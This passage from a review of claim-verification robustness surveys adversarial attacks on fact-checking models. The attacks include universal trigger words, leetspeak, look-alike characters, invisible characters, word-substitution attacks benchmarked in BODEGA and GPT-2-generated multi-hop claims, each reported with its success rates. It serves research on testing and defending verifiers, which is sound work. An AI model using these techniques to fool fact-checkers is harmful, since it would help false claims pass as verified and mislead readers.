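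Much of that collapse came from correct verdicts being counted as errors. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negation words such as "nothing" and "nowhere", which can make a true claim false when placed in front of it, so that Refuted becomes the right answer. When Atanasova and colleagues changed the search to also favour words that kept the claim's meaning, only one of the 18 strongest triggers was a negation word, and F1 fell only to 0.763 overall. For Supported claims pushed towards Refuted, it was 0.702, compared with 0.060 before the change.

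The original search also suggests that the verifier treated negation largely as a sign of falsehood, as the phrase counts in FEVER would lead one to expect. If RoBERTa had understood a negation word as reversing the claim, adding one should have turned Refuted claims into Supported ones about as easily as the other way round. The search was free to use negation words, but the best triggers it found for turning Refuted claims into Supported ones lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.749. This evidence is indirect, because adding a negation word to the front of a sentence often produces nonsense instead of a clean reversal.

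To get more natural sentences, Atanasova and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 write new claims around the triggers. The verifier's F1 was 0.635 on 156 claims built from the meaning-preserving triggers. Compared with ordinary FEVER claims, F1 fell most for Supported claims, from 0.938 to 0.617. It fell from 0.846 to 0.642 for Refuted and from 0.817 to 0.647 for Not Enough Info. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new claims were harder to verify, not because of the trigger words.

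*Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) connects triggers more directly to LMI. It tested models that look for unfair clauses in terms of service and reports that words with high LMI worked as triggers, though less well than those from a gradient search. Finding the high-LMI words required only the training data, not access to the model.

### When the meaning changes but the verdict does not

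A model that relies on a few cues is also insensitive to other words, including words that reverse the meaning. In *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, Flores and Hao (2022) tested this with BERT models that classified political statements or news as real or fake. They negated sentences and swapped the names of Democrats and Republicans so that true statements became false, edits that should usually change the verdict. They also removed intensifying adverbs such as "absolutely", which should not change it.

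| Edit | Verdicts that changed, LIAR model | Verdicts that changed, Kaggle model |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Swapped politicians | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Removed adverbs | 0.0% | 0.9% |

LIAR contains statements by politicians, and the Kaggle dataset contains news articles from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The Kaggle model classified 98.8% of its ordinary test articles correctly but rarely changed its verdict after negation. Both models passed the adverb test, but this is weak evidence of robustness because a model that barely responds to any edit will pass.

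These models received no evidence, so they could check a statement only against what BERT had learned in training. The script that negated sentences also missed some, and the LIAR model was right only 57.5% of the time to begin with. The study is best read as showing that a classifier can score almost perfectly on its own dataset without responding to what the text asserts. Verifiers that receive evidence can have a similar problem, as the decomposable attention model did with negated claims in the 2019 tests.

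### New datasets, new artefacts

Testing a verifier on claims alone will miss any shortcut that lies in the evidence. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, noticed one in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Researchers usually give the verifier only the annotated evidence sentences, which leaves the evidence field empty for every Not Enough Info claim and for no others. A model can therefore identify Not Enough Info claims perfectly by checking whether the field is empty.

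Kumar trained three small language models and BioLinkBERT, a biomedical version of BERT, on 1,008 SciFact examples. All four scored an F1 of 100% on the Not Enough Info label. He then tested them on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims where Not Enough Info claims come with relevant but inconclusive evidence. Their F1 on that label fell to between 0.3% and 27.5%.

Training on HealthVer and testing on SciFact worked much better. The language model Mistral-7B reached 74.3% on Not Enough Info. Kumar takes the difference as proof that the shortcut caused the collapse, and the near-zero scores support that. But the two directions aren't equally hard, because SciFact's test data also has empty evidence fields, which are easy to recognise as insufficient.

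The same problem makes one of Kumar's examples ambiguous. GPT-4o was given the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol, without any evidence, and answered Refuted, apparently from its knowledge of medicine. Mistral-7B, trained on SciFact, correctly answered Not Enough Info. Kumar concludes that training had taught the model to attend to the evidence, but a model that had only learned to associate an empty evidence field with Not Enough Info would give the same answer.

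Datasets written partly by language models can contain strong cues too. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) checked whether surface features, such as word count, could separate right answers from wrong ones in tests of truthfulness. It used AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can detect invented answers, the surface features reached 0.973. On MedHallu, a medical test with wrong answers written by a model, they reached 0.821. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they were close to chance at 0.525. These aren't claim verification datasets, but using a language model to write false claims for training could introduce similar cues.

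### Memory as a shortcut

Large language models can also answer from facts they memorised in training instead of the evidence, even when the dataset has no telltale phrases. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having a verifier judge a claim and cite the sentences it had relied on. They then deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated the process for four rounds. A verifier that depends on the evidence should switch to Not Enough Info once no supporting sentence is left.

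The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy on FEVER remained. A high figure after the removals means the model kept giving its old verdict.

| Verifier (2026 study) | Accuracy before | Retained after first removal | Retained after fourth removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
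| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on FEVER | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |

Keeping a verdict after the first removal isn't always a mistake, because another sentence in the document may also settle the claim. The fourth round is a better test, and by then Gemini and Qwen kept almost none of their original verdicts, while Llama still kept about a third.

Ordinary training on FEVER made Llama more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute such behaviour to memorised knowledge, but a simpler explanation is possible here. They left all Not Enough Info claims out of the training data, so the model was never trained on an example where it should decline to decide, and it may have stopped using that answer altogether. When they added training examples with the evidence removed, the problem almost disappeared on FEVER.

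A model's memory does the most harm when it is wrong, because the model can stick to its verdict despite correct evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to judge claims repeatedly without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. When a model was confident but wrong, correct evidence changed its verdict less than half the time. The rate was 44% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 25% for GPT-4o-mini. When DeepSeek-V3 had been wrong but unsure, it corrected itself in 67% of cases.

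The models also made the opposite error of following bad evidence. When Sun and colleagues gave them false evidence about claims they had confidently judged correctly, DeepSeek-V3 kept its correct verdict 72% of the time, but Llama3-8B only 30%. Whether following the evidence is an error depends on the verifier's job. Sun and colleagues count it as a failure because the resulting verdict is untrue. In the symmetric test, the verifier has to judge a claim against the evidence supplied, so it should follow even invented evidence. The same habit could therefore raise a model's score on the symmetric test and lower it on Sun and colleagues' test.

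Stable verdicts can be equally hard to interpret. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 could reach a verdict from memory on about half of the claims tested. With slanted search prompts, about 50% of the retrieved documents were unique across conditions, but verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4%. The study calls this robustness, but it could also mean that the model made little use of the documents.

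Names may help to trigger memorised answers. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names replaced by placeholders. Replacing the names reduced the share of true claims that the model recognised from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8% because 68% of the claims were false, and the model identified more of those without the names.

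Lu and Setiawan interpret the drop as a sign that the model had memorised how the stories turned out. But removing names can also leave too little information to judge a claim. For example, a claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine lost both the country and the disease. No one could verify what was left, so the model's rejection of it is only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Failures that remain on balanced data

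Phrases in the training claims cannot explain all the accuracy that verifiers lose on the symmetric tests. Models trained not to rely on these phrases recover only part of it. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the best of several such BERT models scored 66.3% on the FEVER symmetric test, 18 points below its score on the ordinary development set.

The Chinese results support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues did not train GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo on CHEF. They showed the models only five examples, too few to teach the dataset's topic cues, yet both models still lost at least 20 points on the new pairs. The models may have learned similar associations in earlier training, or relied on facts that contradicted the invented evidence. Labeling errors in the new pairs may also have contributed.

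Some failures come from misreading the evidence. Kumar describes a claim that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, when the evidence has the comparison reversed. GPT-4o correctly answered Refuted, but Mistral-7B, trained on SciFact, got it wrong, apparently because "ten times" appeared in both texts and it missed that the groups had been swapped.

Contradictions like this were also hard for BioLinkBERT after training on all 10,590 HealthVer examples, which do not have SciFact's empty-field shortcut. When Kumar tested it on SciFact, its F1 was 29.1% for Refuted, compared with 77.9% for Supported and 75.3% for Not Enough Info. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 87.7% and 89.1% on Refuted without training on the dataset, so the weakness is much smaller in these larger models.

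When run with minimal reasoning on HealthVer, GPT-5 answered Not Enough Info so often that it recognised only 8.8% of the Supported claims. Kumar had not trained it on either dataset, so it cannot have learned this habit from their artefacts. He suggests that its general training had made it overcautious.

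## Do small edits to letters and words still fool newer models?

Some small edits interfere with a model before it compares the claim with the evidence, because they disrupt the tokens, the units in which it receives text. Misspellings and odd characters made the models of 2023 and 2024 much less accurate. Newer models lose little accuracy when someone merely polishes a claim, but there seem to be no published rewording tests of the strongest verifiers of 2026.

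### What a misspelling does to a word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. The model learns during training how each token is used. A common word is usually one token, but if someone changes a letter, the result may not be on the list. The tokenizer then has to split it into several shorter tokens that rarely appeared in that order in the model's training data. Typos, phonetic spellings and look-alike characters (such as "ñ" for "n") can all have this effect.

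Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, give an extreme example. They inserted an invisible character after every letter, which leaves the text looking normal on a screen. The tokens for the word "the" change as follows, with a question mark for each invisible character:

| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Before | the |
| After | t, ?, h, ?, e, ? |

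Ordinary misspellings are milder, but they still disrupt the tokens more than changes to whole words do. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) tested five kinds of tokenizer and found that, at a noise level of 10%, character edits changed the token sequence about 6 to 10 times as much as word edits did. Part of that gap is probably because altering one letter in ten affects far more than one word in ten.

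According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens also tend to be more vulnerable to misspellings, because one wrong letter turns a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the misspelled word more like the original.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) links this fragmentation to wrong answers. Misspellings that turned a model's right answer into a wrong one added more tokens to the question, and kept fewer of the original ones, than misspellings that left the answer right. This is a correlation, and badly misspelled text may also be harder to read for other reasons.

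Fragmentation alone does little harm to large models. When Zhuo and colleagues split school maths problems into single characters, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. The invisible characters were far more damaging. Inserting one after each letter cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 95.6% to 57.5%, and inserting three cut it to 2.2%, although DeepSeek-Reasoner still scored 70.6% with three. When they told Qwen3-30B to remove the extra characters first, its accuracy with one per letter rose from 57.5% to 72.8%, so the model could often still recover the original words.

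Small edits may be harder for a claim verifier to handle than tests on maths problems suggest, because the verifier has to match the names in a claim with the names in the evidence. If a name is misspelled in only one of them, the two texts have fewer tokens in common.

### FactEval: 17 edits to FEVER claims

Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, tested this on claims directly. They applied 17 kinds of edit to 9,999 FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. Eleven kinds worked on words:

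- contracting "did not" to "didn't", or the reverse
- shuffling the word order
- writing numbers as words
- repeating a word or a phrase
- making the verb disagree with its subject ("One Dance were by Drake")
- replacing adjectives with synonyms
- adding "and true is true" to the end
- typos and phonetic spellings

The other six changed characters. Four swapped, repeated, inserted or deleted letters, one substituted look-alike characters, and one used leetspeak, an online style that replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols ("5candal is a M3xican band").

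Mamta and Cocarascu trained one verifier, BERT, on FEVER. The other three were language models from 2023 and 2024 that they only prompted: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Some prompts contained only instructions, and others added six solved examples, two for each label. They also asked Mistral and Gemma to reason step by step.

The table gives accuracy on the original claims and after five of the edits. For look-alikes and leetspeak, it shows the heavier of two settings.

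| Verifier | Original | Contractions | Letter swaps | Shuffled words | Look-alikes | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on FEVER | 94.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 70.9% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3, instructions | 57.4% | 47.6% | 39.1% | 35.7% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3, examples | 66.6% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 38.2% |
| Mistral, instructions | 72.7% | 70.3% | 65.7% | 60.3% | 62.6% | 46.6% |
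| Mistral, examples | 83.8% | 81.9% | 74.6% | 59.9% | 69.7% | 43.0% |
| Mistral, step by step | 81.1% | 76.0% | 71.9% | 58.1% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| Gemma, instructions | 77.4% | 75.7% | 70.4% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 50.9% |
| Gemma, examples | 61.3% | 49.5% | 56.4% | 45.0% | 54.2% | 44.3% |
| Gemma, step by step | 72.1% | 66.4% | 62.9% | 52.2% | 57.1% | 44.3% |

Leetspeak lowered scores the most in every row except one. It lowered BERT's score by 45 points and that of Mistral with examples by 41, which left both not far above guessing. Shuffling the words usually had the second-largest effect, though a random shuffle can also change what a claim means.

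Better prompting did not protect the models. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Mistral's accuracy on the original claims by 11 points but slightly lowered it on leetspeak. Step-by-step reasoning had much the same effect. The solved examples lowered Gemma's accuracy even on unedited claims.

Mamta and Cocarascu also report an attack success rate (ASR), but their figures mostly match the relative drop in accuracy. For Mistral with instructions and shuffled words, their ASR of 17.05% equals (72.73 − 60.33) / 72.73. The true ASR is probably higher, because the edits may also have corrected some wrong verdicts.

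Some of the attack success rates reported for Gemma with examples in the prompt do not match its accuracy. For contractions, the reported rate is 7.1%, but accuracy falls from 61.25% to 49.54%, a relative drop of 19.1%. Mamta and Cocarascu call Gemma the most robust model in this setting, but that is doubtful for the edits whose figures do not match.

The drops may also overstate the effect of the edits. BERT lost between 12.2 and 12.7 points on each of five mild edits: contractions, expansions, numbers written as words, verb disagreement and synonyms. Many claims contain no number and nothing to contract, so these edits should have left much of the test set unchanged. Such similar losses suggest that the edited test sets differed from the original in some other way, perhaps in their formatting or in which claims they included. If so, about 12 of the 45 points that BERT lost on leetspeak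 came from that difference. Comparisons between edits are therefore more reliable than the size of any single drop.

The published examples suggest that many failures were changes to Not Enough Info. With a few look-alike characters in "Matches were contested at SummerSlam", all three language models changed their verdict from Supported to Not Enough Info. That verdict is wrong, but it does not endorse a false claim. Letter swaps in "LinkedIn is based in Russia" had a worse effect on Llama 3 with examples, which changed its verdict from Refuted to Supported. Mistral and Gemma changed theirs to Not Enough Info.

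Newer models may handle odd characters better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters and recover the original letters, but miss some that people can read easily. Researchers still use the FactEval edits for comparison, for example in *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which attacks fact-checkers that search the web.

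### BODEGA: an attacker who keeps trying

Mamta and Cocarascu chose the words to edit at random. An attacker could instead try many edits and keep one that works. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces a benchmark called BODEGA that simulates this. Its attackers can see the model's verdict and confidence and query it as often as they like. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

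The fact-checking part of BODEGA uses 405 claims from FEVER, all labelled Supported or Refuted. Attackers may edit the evidence as well as the claim. BODEGA scores each attempt as follows:

BODEGA score = success × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling

Success is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. A trained model rates the similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. Similarity of spelling depends on how many single-character changes would turn one text into the other:

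Similarity of spelling = 1 − (smallest number of changes) / (length of the longer text)

For example, a successful edit with a meaning similarity of 0.72 and a spelling similarity of 0.95 scores 1 × 0.72 × 0.95, or 0.68. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts, with failures counted as zero.

The table shows three of the eight attacks on the fact-checking task, averaged over the four models tested.

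| Attack | What it edits | Verdicts changed | Meaning | Spelling | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 31% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| SCPN | Whole sentences | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The paraphrasing attack, SCPN, changed twice as many verdicts as the letter edits but received a far lower BODEGA score. The lower score is partly deserved because SCPN's meaning score was poor. However, the BODEGA score is also multiplied by spelling similarity, which penalises even a perfect paraphrase for using different words, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous paraphrasing is.

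Replacing words worked much better than editing letters, which seems to contradict the leetspeak results. The results probably differ because DeepWordBug changed only about 2% of the characters, whereas FactEval's heavier leetspeak setting aimed to change half. A few misspellings fool a verifier less often than a well-chosen synonym does. Misspelling most of a sentence is effective, but any reader would notice it.

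Przybyła and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. The next table gives the best attack score against each model, both for making a false claim pass as true (evasion) and for changing the verdict in either direction.

| Model | F1 without attack | Best score, evasion | Best score, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (1 million parameters) | 0.753 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| BERT (340 million) | 0.936 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
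| Gemma 2B | 0.970 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.973 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The best evasion score against Gemma 7B was 27% higher than the best against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that smaller models may be a better choice where people try to deceive the system, but the evidence for this is thin. The score includes similarity, so the 27% doesn't mean that 27% more verdicts changed. For attacks in either direction, the gap was only 9%. When the task was to recognise news from highly partisan sources, the score was higher against BERT (0.57) than against Gemma 7B (0.31). Greater size and accuracy neither reliably protected these models nor consistently made them weaker.

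The scores may also flatter the attacks, since 5 of the 20 best-scoring fact-checking edits that the researchers inspected had substantially changed the meaning.

### Added details and added doubt

Correctly spelled edits can also cause errors. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) studied models that check whether a given source supports a text, which is nearly the same task as claim verification. They altered 20 claims from FEVER 2.0 in ways such as adding a topic, naming a source, introducing doubt or adding a negation. People then checked and corrected the altered claims.

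The table shows accuracy for four models without extra training.

| Edit | Correct verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic added | Unchanged | 90% | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Source added | Unchanged | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Hedge | Unchanged | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Hedge | Reversed | 50% | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Negation added | Reversed | 65% | 65% | 88% | 59% |

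GPT-4o judged 83.3% of ordinary FEVER 2.0 claims correctly, and it did about as well on edited claims when the edit left the correct verdict unchanged. Its accuracy was much lower when the edit reversed the verdict. This resembles the 2019 results, in which negation usually did more harm than rephrasing.

The figures for hedges are less certain because each comes from only 20 claims, which gives GPT-4o's 50% a margin of error of more than 20 points either way. The hedges are also strange. One altered claim is that the general public doubts a screenwriter's date of birth and profession. A biography of the screenwriter would not cover what the public doubts, so Not Enough Info would be a sensible verdict, but the test allowed only Supported and Refuted. A model marked wrong on such a claim may still have understood it.

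### When a language model polishes the claim

Many people now ask a language model to tidy their writing, so the wording of claims often changes without any intent to deceive. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, published in October 2026, measured how such rewriting affects 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models have between 2 and 38 billion parameters and come from five families, including Google's Gemma 4.

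The researchers took claims from scientific papers and had a language model rewrite them in five ways: to correct the grammar, improve the fluency, match an academic style, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. The model also made two versions by inserting a single word, either a hedge such as "approximately" or a decorative word such as "noteworthy".

Each claim came with two images of a table or figure, one that supports the claim and an altered one that refutes it. The main measure was paired accuracy, the share of claims the model judged correctly against both images. The table shows five of the models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the original.

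| Model | Original | Grammar | Fluency | Impress reviewers | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.7% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 57.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.0% | 58.5% | 57.9%* | 56.5%* | 55.7%* |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 35.3% | 36.2% | 40.1%* | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 33.8% | 29.6% | 30.7% | 29.4% | 27.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.3% | 13.5%* |

The study made 77 comparisons of this kind, 7 for each model. Only 5 were significant, and one of those was an improvement. Correcting the grammar or matching an academic style made no significant difference to any model's paired accuracy. These effects are much smaller than those in FactEval, though the edits were also much gentler.

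InternVL3-38B lost 6.5 points on cautious claims, more than Gemma-4-31B did. The loss wasn't statistically significant, but it could still be real. The researchers tested InternVL3-38B on fewer claims, which made a real loss harder to detect.

Gemma-4-31B, the second most accurate of the 11 models on the original claims, is the main exception to the general stability. Cautious rewording made it accept more claims that the image refuted, while rewording meant to impress made it reject more claims that the image supported.

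### Is it a mistake to trust a hedged claim more?

To measure smaller changes in each model's leaning, the study also ran every test ten times and recorded how often the model answered "support". Cautious rewriting raised that share in all 11 models, whichever image they saw. With the refuting image, where "support" is the wrong answer, the share rose by 2.4 to 9.0 points. A single hedging word raised it by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Rewriting to impress reviewers significantly lowered the share for supported claims in six models.

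These shifts had little effect on accuracy because, for most claims, the models gave the same answer in nearly every run. If a model answers "support" in one run out of ten, raising that rate by five percentage points won't change the majority verdict. The shifts would matter more for claims on which the model's answers are already split.

Individual verdicts were less stable than overall accuracy. After most rewrites, between 3% and 15% of verdicts changed, but changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Some of these changes may be random variation, since each probability comes from only ten answers.

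Whether the shift is an error depends on the evidence. A hedged claim is easier to support because more facts are compatible with it. If a table gives 46.4%, the claim that 46.6% of participants had finished primary school is false, but the claim that approximately 46.6% had done so is reasonable, so adding the hedge should change the verdict. If the table gives 30%, both claims are false, and the verdict should stay the same.

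To separate the two cases, the researchers excluded rewrites that placed a hedge directly before a number, unit or comparison. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect of cautious rewriting on refuted claims barely changed, at 4.4 points compared with 4.5 for all the rewrites, so the loosening of exact numbers can't explain most of the shift. But "suggested" is also weaker than "indicated", and their filter would not catch that change. Human annotators judged that about a fifth of the remaining cautious rewrites had changed the meaning. Some of the shift is probably a genuine bias towards modest wording, but the study cannot show how much.

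The same problem affects rewrites that make a claim sound stronger. One rewrite changed a claim that a language model had "excelled" at writing to say that it had reached "peak performance". Qwen3-VL-8B answered "support" in nine of ten runs for the original and in none for the rewrite. The study's label for both is Supported, but the second claim is stronger, so the model may have been right to reject it.

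In the Qwen3-VL family, larger models generally reacted more strongly to such changes in tone. Rewriting to impress reviewers lowered support for supported claims by 0.5 points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 6.5 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Larger models may be more easily swayed by style, or they may notice more of the differences in meaning.

### What researchers have tested on the models of 2026

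Gemma 4 was released in 2026 but is far from the strongest model of that year. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to be the most capable verifier with published results on reworded claims. Aarnes and Setty tested it on real-world claims containing numbers, supplying gold evidence and running each test once.

Edits that left the value unchanged had little effect. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 78.1% on the original true claims, 77.0% with the word "about" added, 81.4% with digits written as words or the reverse, and 82.4% with a range in place of the exact number. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, scored 74.7% on the originals and 70.8%, 74.7% and 74.3% after the same three edits. Adding "about" did not make either model more likely to accept a true claim, unlike the hedges in the October study. But only 139 claims had this edit, so the differences amount to a few claims.

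The large failures came from edits that were supposed to make a true claim false. When Aarnes and Setty hid a claim's number behind # symbols and expected the answer "false", GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17%, its lowest score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.6%. It is debatable whether these are errors, because a claim with its number hidden is incomplete and the models could only answer true or false. Both models averaged roughly 87% to 88% on the other label-changing edits.

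Inverted values are a clearer weakness, although the test contained only 52 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro correctly rejected 39.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 53.9%. Both rejected more than 90% of claims in which a random number replaced the real one.

The available results for more recent models measure other things. *SciTrue* (2026) used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to check scientific claims from the same dataset as the October study, but did not reword them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were almost as accurate on figures as on tables, with gaps of 2.5 and 1.8 points, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B had a gap of 14.4. The first two models read evidence better than the open models do, but their verdicts might still change if the claims were reworded.

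*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as editors of scientific papers, not as verifiers. Depending on the instructions, GPT-6 Astra softened between 7% and 33% of the papers' claims, and Claude Opus 5.5 softened between 3% and 15%. Hedging is a common side effect of revising text with these models, and it is also the kind of edit that most consistently changed verdicts in the October study.

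| Model | Tested as a verifier on reworded claims? |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B and 31B) | Yes, with claims polished or hedged by a language model |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes, but only with edits to numbers |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | Apparently not, only on claims as written |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | Apparently not, only as editors |

The models in the last two rows also seem to have no published results on misspelled claims like those in FactEval. Given their general ability, they would probably cope better than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models of 2023 and 2024. This is still worth testing, because Gemma-4-31B was among the most accurate models in its study and also among the most affected by rewording.

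## Why do vague, persuasive and multi-fact claims cause larger drops?

A polished claim usually means the same thing as the original, so a verifier that can interpret the evidence should still be able to judge it. Accuracy falls further when the new wording changes the verifier's task by combining facts that no single sentence contains together, stating a fact in persuasive language, or replacing an exact detail with a vague one.

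### Claims that need several facts

For the 2019 FEVER 2.0 competition, Hidey and colleagues wrote 1,000 claims of seven types, mostly by extending or altering existing FEVER claims. The table gives the competing systems' average failure rate on each type. Under the competition's rules, a system failed on a claim if it returned the wrong evidence, even if it correctly labeled the claim Supported or Refuted.

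| Claim type | Example of the change | Supported | Refuted | Not Enough Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Two claims joined with "and" | – | 55% | 63% |
| Multi-hop | A film's director described by another film he wrote | 88% | 93% | 50% |
| Unverifiable addition | "Born in Seattle" added to a claim about citizenship | – | – | 50% |
| Date manipulation | "In 2001" becomes "4 years before 2005" | 59% | 80% | 46% |
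| Multi-hop dates | Two events on different pages compared in time | 98% | 98% | 29% |
| Ambiguous name | Kate Hudson the activist, not the actress | 50% | – | – |
| Word substitution | "Filming" becomes "shooting" | 70% | 70% | 38% |

Claims that linked two pages caused the largest drops, especially when they also required comparing dates. Some of the figures for multi-hop dates come from only a few claims, five for Refuted and four for Not Enough Info. The rates for Not Enough Info are lower partly because a system whose search fails can give that answer and be right by accident.

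The failure rates don't show whether the search or the verdict went wrong. Hidey and colleagues also published separate figures for their own first system, built on BERT in 2019.

| Claim type | Correct labels | Gold evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 17.0% | 92.0% |
| Date manipulation | 31.0% | 79.6% |
| Word substitution | 33.3% | 65.7% |
| Multi-hop | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous name | 70.8% | 62.5% |
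| Multi-hop dates | 3.3% | 10.3% |

The system usually found the evidence for conjunctions and altered dates but then misjudged the claim. For multi-hop claims, it mostly failed to find the evidence, and many of its correct labels must have been guesses or based on incomplete evidence. The team's repaired system found more of the evidence for multi-hop claims but labeled fewer of them correctly, so better search alone did not solve the problem.

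Claims with multi-hop dates defeated both parts of the system. One of them states that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup, an ice hockey tournament, was born before the first Canada Cup. Checking it takes four steps:

1. The page on the 1976 tournament identifies the player as Bobby Orr.
2. Orr's own page gives his year of birth as 1948.
3. The tournament first took place in 1976.
4. Since 1948 is before 1976, the claim is Supported.

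The first system did not retrieve the two pages it needed. The repaired system retrieved both but could not make the final comparison. A person who knew that the 1976 tournament was the first would not need Orr's date of birth to judge the claim, because nobody can win a prize before being born.

### Mixed facts and implied numbers

The winning attack in FEVER 2.0 used GEM, a modified version of the language model GPT-2, to combine facts from different Wikipedia articles. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019, *TMLab*) gave the model text from two linked articles and some words from the second, then had it continue from the title of the first. One generated claim describes Remmina, a program for controlling another computer remotely, as a client for Windows that must run on a Linux system. Remmina does run on Linux, but the article does not describe it as a Windows program, so a verifier that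 checks only the Linux part will miss the unsupported Windows part.

The systems' failure rate of nearly 80% on the claims submitted by Niewiński and colleagues reflects more than the effect of mixing facts, because people wrote 51 of the 155 claims. GEM rarely produced true statements, so the team wrote Supported claims by hand, using double negatives, comparisons and words with two meanings. The team did not report a failure rate for each type of claim.

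People also found GEM's claims hard to judge. Two linguists who labelled them independently agreed on only 58.5% of the claims, so some of the systems' errors may reflect unclear claims as well as weak reasoning.

A claim that compares two quantities can require a similar inference when the evidence does not compare them directly. Kim and Allan (2019), in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, used the claim that the Spanish town of Nerva is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Nerva's page places the town in the province of Huelva, which covers 10,148 square kilometres, while Madhya Pradesh covers 308,252. A town cannot be larger than the province that contains it, so the claim is Refuted even if the page does not give Nerva's area. The evidence about Huelva is hard to retrieve because the claim never mentions the province.

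About half of the team's 203 claims followed this pattern. The competition's annotators checked a sample of 47 and accepted 36 as grammatical and correctly labelled. During development, Kim and Allan also tried simpler comparisons, such as the claim that Borneo is larger than Crete. Only two of seven systems labelled it correctly, although Wikipedia ranks Borneo as the world's third-largest island and Crete as the 88th.

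### Newer models still miss the less obvious part

Recent language models are much better at such inferences, but the weakness remains. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested whether models check every part of a claim or only the most prominent part. They compared two kinds of false claim about scientific evidence. In the ordinary kind, the most prominent part is wrong. In the harder kind, that part is right, and the error is in a less obvious part, such as a relationship between two results.

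The table shows how often three models correctly rejected the ordinary claims and then the harder ones.

| Model | Clinical trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

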